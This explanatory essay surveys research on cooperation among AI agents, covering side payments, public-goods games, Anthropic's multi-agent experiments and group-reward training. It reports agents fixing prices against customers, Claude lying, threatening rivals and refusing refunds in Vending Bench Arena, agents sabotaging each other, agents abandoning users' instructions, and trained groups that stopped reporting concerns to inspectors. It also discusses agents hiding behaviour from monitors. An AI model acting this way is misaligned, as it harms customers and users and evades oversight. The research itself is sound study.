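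Earlier work on contracts sought a stronger guarantee. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied agents that learn by trial and error and can agree to binding transfers of reward. One agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it. The paper proves that if the choice of contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its largest possible total reward.

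However, the proposer can keep most of the gain. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, A could propose a contract in which both cooperate and B transfers 0.9 to A. B would then get 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it gets without a contract, and A would get 2.9. The result is efficient and individually rational, but very unequal. If all the agents can propose contracts and vote on them, as in CoopEval, B may get a better deal, but the guarantee no longer holds.

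### When players can make offers without a signature

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) modelled players who can promise each other payments without needing consent. All players make their promises simultaneously, and the payments depend on how the game turns out. The promises are binding and cost nothing to make, and everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie proved that the outcome is not always efficient, even though the Coase theorem would seem to apply. Players use offers to improve their own share as well as to reward cooperation.

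A prisoner's dilemma with a bigger temptation to defect shows how.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| A defects | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating earns a player 3 less than defecting if the other player cooperates, and 2 less if the other defects. If each promises to pay the other 3.1 for cooperating, both want to cooperate. The payments then cancel, and each ends up with 4.

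A can do better by changing its promises to commit itself to defecting, which lowers the payment B needs to cooperate. It offers B only 2.1 for cooperating and promises to return whatever B pays it. A then gains nothing by cooperating, so B knows that A will defect. B gets 2.1 if it cooperates anyway and 2 if it defects, so it cooperates. A ends up with 7 − 2.1 = 4.9, and the total falls from 8 to 7.

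B can do the same to A. Each can secure almost 5 if it can predict the other's promise, but the two have at most 8 to divide, so no predictable pair of offers can keep both cooperating.

This problem depends on the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that one-sided offers cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With CoopEval's payoffs, though, A would have to pay B slightly more than 1 to cooperate, which would leave A with less than 2. A would do no better than under mutual cooperation, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does.

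Promises of payment are harder to cancel when there are more than two players. In a two-player game, A receives all the money B promises, so A can cancel the promise by returning the money. If there is a third player, C, then B can promise to pay C a large sum if B defects. A cannot return money that goes to C, so A would have to outbid the promise from its own funds. Jackson and Wilkie found that with three or more players, offers can support efficient outcomes, but the inefficient equilibria of the original game can also survive.

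Paltseva and Ellingsen found nearly the reverse for negotiated contracts, because in their model players cause problems by staying out of the agreement. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players cannot stop others from making offers that change the game, but they can make a credible promise to a third player if there is one.

Changing how players make offers may solve the problem. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) goes beyond a single round of offers by having players submit payments to a mediator, which can end the offer stage and then enforce the transfers. The paper also describes older public-goods schemes that reach efficiency by restricting offers, for instance to payments proportional to certain actions. These limits make it harder for A to promise to return B's money.

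### Public goods without contracts

Other experiments have found much more voluntary cooperation than CoopEval did. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put five copies of the same model into a 20-round public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and every token it contributed returned 0.32 tokens to each of the five agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed about 10 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12, DeepSeek V3 8.4, Grok 3 only 1.5 and Qwen Plus none.

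These averages are not very stable. Under the same no-communication condition, Gemini contributed something in 96 per cent of its decisions in this experiment but in only 55.5 per cent in another. Public messages raised the average for all six models from 59 to 92 per cent. Private messages alone raised it to only 70 per cent, and Gemini contributed less often with them than without communication.

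When groups could exchange messages and also had a manager that could fine other agents, Grok went from contributing in 16 per cent of decisions to contributing in all of them. Qwen rose from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent, but still promised contributions that it did not make. The manager may have added little, since messages alone raised Grok to 95 per cent and Qwen to 62 per cent.

A few unconditional contributors can also sustain cooperation in a group. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The agents contributed about 55 per cent of their wealth at first, and this share fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round when contributions were anonymous. The decline nearly stopped when a program that always contributed all its wealth replaced one of the agents. When two such programs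 replaced agents, contributions rose from round to round.

The improvement did not last when the researchers moved the agents into a single round with strangers. Agents that had played beside the generous programs contributed no more than the others. Even in the original groups, the agents partly free-rode on the programs, giving less relative to what they expected from others when the programs were present.

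### Collective risk and the habit of equal shares

In a collective-risk game, members contribute to prevent a shared loss. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised less than 120 units in total (20 each if shared equally), everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability.

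The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below one half, and exactly 120 units in total when it is higher. At a risk of 10 per cent, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if they meet the target. At 90 per cent, they keep an average of only 4 if nobody contributes.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 at every positive risk. Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more, including after the group had reached its target. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk. By contrast, groups of people in the original version of this experiment reached the target half the time at a risk of 90 per cent and never at 10 per cent.

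The wording of the instructions helps explain why these models looked so much more generous than CoopEval's. The standard prompt did not state a goal, whereas CoopEval's prompt told agents to maximise their own points. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from about 20 units to 0.3, and Gemini's to 1.4. But at positive risks, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20, and only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk.

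A group that contributes exactly enough can easily fail when its members differ. A Qwen agent usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than needed, so they could absorb the shortfall.

None of these experiments gives evidence that stronger reasoning makes agents contribute more. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and one by Li and Shirado, which found that reasoning models were less cooperative. In CoopEval's closest comparison, Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.03 points in the public goods game both with and without extended reasoning, because it almost always kept its point. The collective-risk study did not make this comparison, and it used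 versions of Qwen and Grok without extended reasoning.

Selection also worked differently in the collective-risk game, where no contract or mediator punished low contributions. A player that gives less keeps more than the others in its group, so selection in a population of only six favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90 per cent, the selected groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of a randomly chosen model. In a population of 30, where agents met in many different groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk because its groups succeeded more often.

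CoopEval's selection results assume a very large population. In a small one, a contract may need a larger penalty than the one calculated earlier. If a defector pays a cooperator 1.2 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the defector earns 1.8, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. But the cooperator earns only 1.2, so an owner who copies the more successful of the two agents would choose the defector. The cooperator earns more than the defector only if the penalty exceeds 1.5.

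## AI agents that form groups without being told how

CoopEval offered its agents contracts and mediators. Many AI agents will meet without either and will have to decide for themselves whether to work together, compete or keep apart. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic describes what groups of its own Claude agents did when it gave them goals but few or no rules for dealing with each other.

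### Sellers that fix prices

In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods in a pricing game. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, any price above 10 gives a rival a reason to undercut it. In a single round, competition should therefore push the price down to about 10 and leave the sellers with almost no profit.

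When the selling agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, sellers that expect to meet again can cooperate without a contract. If *n* sellers share a profit of 1 in each round and the chance of another round is always *p*, keeping to the high price earns each an average of (1/*n*) / (1 − *p*) in total. Undercutting earns nearly 1 once, and nothing afterwards if the others cut their prices to cost, so it doesn't pay as long as

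*p ≥ 1 − 1/n*.

Three sellers need at least a two-thirds chance of another round to sustain collusion, and eight need at least 87.5 per cent. A public board makes collusion easier because the other sellers see a price cut at once and can match it before the seller who made it gains much.

The cartel's customers pay for its profit. Suppose 100 customers each want one item, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between 10 and 20. At a price of 10, which just covers the sellers' costs, they all buy and together gain 500. The sellers would earn most at a price of 15, where only half of the customers buy. The sellers then make 250, and the customers' gain falls by 375 to 125.

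A coalition can therefore be stable and profitable for all its members while lowering the combined payoff of everyone affected. The grand coalition in this market would include the customers. By Coase's reasoning, they could pay the sellers between 250 and 375 to charge 10, and both sides would gain. But each customer would rather leave that payment to the other 99, which is the problem Olson described.

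Training affects how readily AI agents form groups on their own. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. In the test, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude on business tasks and to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

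### A queue with too many requests

Another group of agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly flooded it with automated requests, sending them 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

Each agent had a reason to send more requests. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks one at random. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance of being picked. If one agent starts sending 30 a second, its chance rises to 30/39, or 77 per cent. Once all ten do the same, each is back at 10 per cent, and the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. Before the cooperative, the salmon boats at Chignik raced each other in the same way, with bigger engines instead of more requests.

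Anthropic traces many such failures to the agents' similarity. Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. Similarity helps sellers, who only have to match each other's prices, but it hurts in a queue, where somebody has to wait. It also did not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

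Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It suggests giving agents a common forum where they can agree on rules for sharing a resource. Such a forum could have helped with the queue, but the sellers used their private channel to fix prices.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the third experiment, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed, and only one version could end up running on the server. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

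The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four kinds: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict; and runs that never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
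| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force and then a truce |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had used force |

Final outcomes improved greatly from the older models to Mythos 5, but they don't show that Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force more quickly.

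Only one of the three agents could succeed, but all three had much to gain from a deal. They were copies of one model, so each had perhaps a one in three chance of winning a fight, and fighting damaged the program they were all working on. A fair lottery would have given each the same chance without the damage.

Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best, and the losers accepted the result. The contest was not entirely fair, because the agent working in Rust had proposed a measurable test after noting that Rust would probably win. Nothing forced the losers to accept the result, so the agreement was self-enforcing.

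The contest ended the conflict, but the two losers abandoned their users' instructions. An agreement among agents can therefore leave out the people they work for. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

### Groupings that nobody wants to leave

Agents can also avoid conflict by hardly working together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference.

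Working alone may be sensible if coordination is burdensome enough. Checking this means comparing an agent's current group with every other group it could move to. A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather switch to another group or work alone while the others stay where they are. This definition lets an agent join a group without its members' consent.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether language models reach such groupings. They used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, to answer questions that needed mathematics, facts or logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three skills. A group counted as good at a skill if any member was, but larger groups had higher coordination costs. The members shared the resulting value equally, so each agent in a group of *k* received

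*(average of the group's best scores − 0.15 × k^1.3) / k*.

Agents could move one at a time, for up to 30 rounds. The table shows how often the final grouping counted as Nash-stable in 400 runs of each kind.

| How the agents chose | Counted as stable |
|---|---|
| Prompt that went through skills, value and coordination costs | 73.2% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Always joining the group with the highest payoff | 52.1% |
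| Plain question | 41.8% |
| Random groups | 28.3% |

Guo and colleagues illustrate the formula with three invented agents. The first two have scores of (0.68, 0.30, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.65, 0.30). Taking the higher score in each position gives the pair 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.58. Subtracting a coordination cost of 0.37 leaves 0.21, or about 0.10 each. If all three agents work together, each gets only 0.02. They describe this as a trade-off between more skills and higher coordination costs.

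The comparison leaves out the option of working alone. By the same formula, the three agents get 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 by themselves, about three times what the first two get as a pair. No pair gives its members more than 0.12 each, so all three agents do best alone.

Given their skill scores, each of the six agents in the experiment would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, but at most 0.19 in any pair. Even with perfect scores in all three skills, the members of a pair would get only 0.32 each, and members of larger groups would get less. The only Nash-stable grouping is therefore the one that leaves all six alone. Yet the groups in the experiment averaged 2.1 members.

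In one run that the study describes as stable, a GPT-4 agent stopped working alone and joined two others because its skill in mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. By the formula, its payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

The comparison figures look wrong too. Only one of the 203 ways to group six agents leaves everyone alone, so random groups should almost never be stable, but they were counted as stable 28.3 per cent of the time. Agents that always took the highest payoff should have each stayed alone and reached stability in every run, but they reached it in only 52.1 per cent.

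The way the study checked for stability probably explains this. It asked each agent three times whether it would rather be in another group and took the majority answer. The 73.2 per cent is therefore how often all six agents said they were content, even if some could have done better in another group. The rate also rises when agents repeat their answers more consistently, and consistency was 64 per cent with the plain question and 86 per cent with the detailed prompt. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently prefers the wrong group still helps to make a grouping stable.

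The agents may also have given more weight to answering correctly than to the payoff in the formula. In that case their choices were not necessarily mistakes, but the percentages still do not measure stability in the game the paper defines. The percentages also come from models released in early 2024, which were far weaker than those in Anthropic's experiments. Newer models might make better choices, or they might make bad ones more consistently.

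### When members' skills overlap

Sometimes no grouping is stable. An appendix to the same study gives an example with a single skill, on which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak one scores 0.4. Alone they get 0.85 and 0.25. Together they get 0.32 each, because the weak agent adds nothing that the strong one lacks. The weak agent therefore wants to join whenever they are apart, and the strong one wants to leave whenever they are together. If the weak agent needed permission to join, they would stay apart.

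*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) explains more generally why overlapping skills cause problems. Shapley proved in 1971 that if every agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, a core exists and the Shapley value lies in it. A coder and a tester might meet this condition, since each is more useful with the other. Agents with overlapping skills add less as the group grows, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

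Suppose two agents check software for errors. Either one alone finds errors worth 6, but they find many of the same ones, so together they find errors worth only 8. A stable division would have to give each at least 6, or 12 in all.

Eslami leaves open whether games of this kind have a core. They do not if an agent that leaves can earn its full stand-alone value elsewhere. When agents with overlapping skills join one at a time, none adds more than it could earn alone, and at least one adds less. The total is therefore too small to pay every agent what it could earn alone. The answer changes if there is only one program to check, because a checker that leaves may then find no other work and would accept much less than 6 to stay. What it can get by leaving depends on what the other checker does, as with the farm that stopped paying for the ditch.

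The practical lesson from Eslami's simulation of 500 tasks is to use fewer agents. The best groups averaged two members out of a possible eight, and using all eight achieved only 39 per cent of the best result. However, the agents were sets of invented skill scores, and the scoring formula favoured small groups by penalising every agent and any redundant work.

### Giving up points for the group

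A seller joins a cartel because it expects to earn more. But in a mid-2026 incident at OpenAI, some agents gave up their own task scores to help others. Perrault and Wilder (2026) use this case in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* to ask why AI agents cooperate. Nobody rewarded the agents for helping, which leaves two main explanations.

The first is that training rewarded the group as a whole. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If every agent's reward is the sum of the group's scores, giving up one point raises an agent's expected reward whenever the others together gain more than one point on average. Suppose an agent in a group of five can give up a guaranteed point to raise each of the other four agents' chances of earning a point by 30 percentage points. It loses 1 point and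 the others gain 1.2 on average, so the expected sum rises by 0.2. If the agent were trained only on its own score, its reward would fall by 1.

A summed reward avoids the problem in Holmström's theorem because a training signal can credit every agent with the whole total, whereas shares of a catch must add up to one. But an agent that did nothing useful gets the same credit as one that did all the work, so it takes many training attempts to identify which behaviour helped.

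The other explanation is obedience. Developers also train agents to assist a lead agent that hands out tasks. Such an assistant does well by carrying out its instructions without asking how they serve the overall goal. It might learn to follow any instruction it finds in its surroundings, even one from an agent with no authority over it. It would then give up its score because it was told to, without weighing what the others gained. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks this kind of training played an important part in making its agents defer to others.

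The two explanations can overlap, since an assistant may be trained on the lead agent's score, which is a shared reward. But they predict different behaviour if researchers vary the instruction and the benefit separately. The table shows when an agent would give up one point.

| | Others gain 4 in total | Others gain 0.5 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent tells it to | Both explanations predict that it will | Only obedience predicts that it will |
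| Nobody tells it to | Only a summed reward predicts that it will | Neither predicts that it will |

A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same group tasks, rewarding one for the group's total score and the other for each agent's own score. If only the first learned to make sacrifices, the reward would be the likely cause. If both did, something else in their training would have to explain it.

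### What the experiments so far suggest

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) carried out the first half of that test. They trained a model to work in groups of up to nine agents, with one acting as chief executive and the others as specialists it could hire. They based every agent's training signal on the group's total reward. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in 10 per cent of the group runs at the start of training and in close to 60 per cent near the end.

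The researchers also tested, at ten points during training, whether agents would sacrifice themselves. In the story, eight agents shared a supply of air, and two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. Agents were already making this sacrifice at the first test. With further training, unnecessary departures fell from 0.73 to 0.20 per run. The share of agents who obeyed when the group chose them by lot rose from 61 to 68 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

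This fits the first explanation slightly better, since sacrifice came to depend more on whether it helped, while obedience hardly changed. But Zarov and colleagues ran the first test after 50 of the 200 training steps, so they cannot tell whether group training created the willingness to sacrifice. They also did not train a matching model on individual tasks for comparison. The agents first failed in the last test. In 2 of 30 runs, most of the agents chosen by lot stayed, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out for everyone.

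The summed reward also did not make agents generous in general. In a public goods game, they contributed 49 per cent of their tokens at the first test, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half at the end. When they could punish each other, they always contributed at least 94 per cent. In a stag hunt, a game in which a risky joint hunt pays more than a safe solo one if enough agents take part, the share choosing the joint hunt fell from 98 to 56 per cent. The agents' reasoning showed more concern that others would not turn up, but it did not become more selfish.

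Training agents on individual rewards, rather than a summed reward, seems to make them less cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that standard reinforcement learning with several agents makes language models opportunistic, even when they start out cooperative. This suggests that the choice of reward matters, but it does not show that a summed reward produces sacrifice.

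Some cooperation looks more like habit than calculation. Huynh and colleagues paired language models with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution to the common fund a loss. The best response was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. The models were not obeying another agent's request, so a habit of giving could be a third explanation for sacrifice.

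Perrault and Wilder tested whether agents cared about others by changing who would benefit. In their simulation, each agent earned credits to pay its own running costs and shut down if it ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to shut down so that another agent could gain 10,000 credits if the prompt called that agent its "continuation", but almost never if the prompt called it its "fork", though both words described an identical copy. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other agent's credits as highly as its own and let itself shut down to keep others running. It was less protective of an agent that spent its spare credits on video games.

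GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous with credits when future partners would be able to see its choices, which suggests that it gave partly to get something in return. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, so it probably wasn't helping to build a good reputation. Nobody had told either model to help, but they may have inferred what the researchers wanted to see, and Perrault and Wilder expect different wording to produce different results.

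An agent's explanation of its choice doesn't reliably show why the agent made it. Several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. Researchers therefore have to vary what the agent and the others stand to gain, and observe what it does.

### What different rewards encourage

Rewarding agents as a group to encourage them to help each other can have side effects. In the table below, agent A can choose whether to take each of three actions, which also affect agent B. The figures show how each action changes A's reward under three designs.

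| Action | Sum of A's and B's scores | A's own score | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses 1 and B gains 3 | +2 | −1 | −4 |
| A loses 1 and B loses 3 | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| A and B gain 1 each and an outsider loses 10 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

Rewarding A for the sum of its score and B's encourages it to help B, while rewarding A for its lead over B encourages it to harm B even when that lowers A's own score. An agent rewarded only for its own score does neither, but it will join B in harming the outsider, just as the sellers in the pricing game harmed their customers. The summed reward strengthens the incentive to harm the outsider because the sum leaves out the outsider's loss.

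Anderson describes the failures to expect as developers train more agents together. Fully shared rewards may teach agents to drop their own tasks when a group asks them to, which makes large-scale collusion more likely. Limits on message length add to the risk, because agents pressed to be brief may develop ways of communicating that people find hard to read.

Zarov and colleagues found signs that groups trained in this way can stop reporting concerns to outsiders. In one test, agents could have taken control from a human committee, and none did. In the same test, agents reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at training step 50, but in at most 7 per cent of runs from step 100 onwards. Reporting also collapsed in a second test, which involved a cyberattack. In a third, about a falsified safety report, it fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that agents stopped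 reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the group, but their experiments could not confirm this.

Developers could instead reward each agent for its contribution, but this gives agents a reason to look more useful than they are. They may claim credit for other agents' work, leave the effort to others, or hide their own work so others can't build on it. Eslami adds that agents might exaggerate their confidence to be chosen for a task, or send unnecessary messages to appear busy.

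Competitive rewards lead to conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents, as in Vending Bench Arena. Training agents to resist exploitation by rivals may also make them hold their goals more firmly, which would make them harder for people to correct.

Anderson doubts that developers can fix these problems by adding another AI model to detect and penalise bad behaviour. If the behaviour still earns a high reward when undetected, training will favour agents that hide it better, and they may learn to hide it together.
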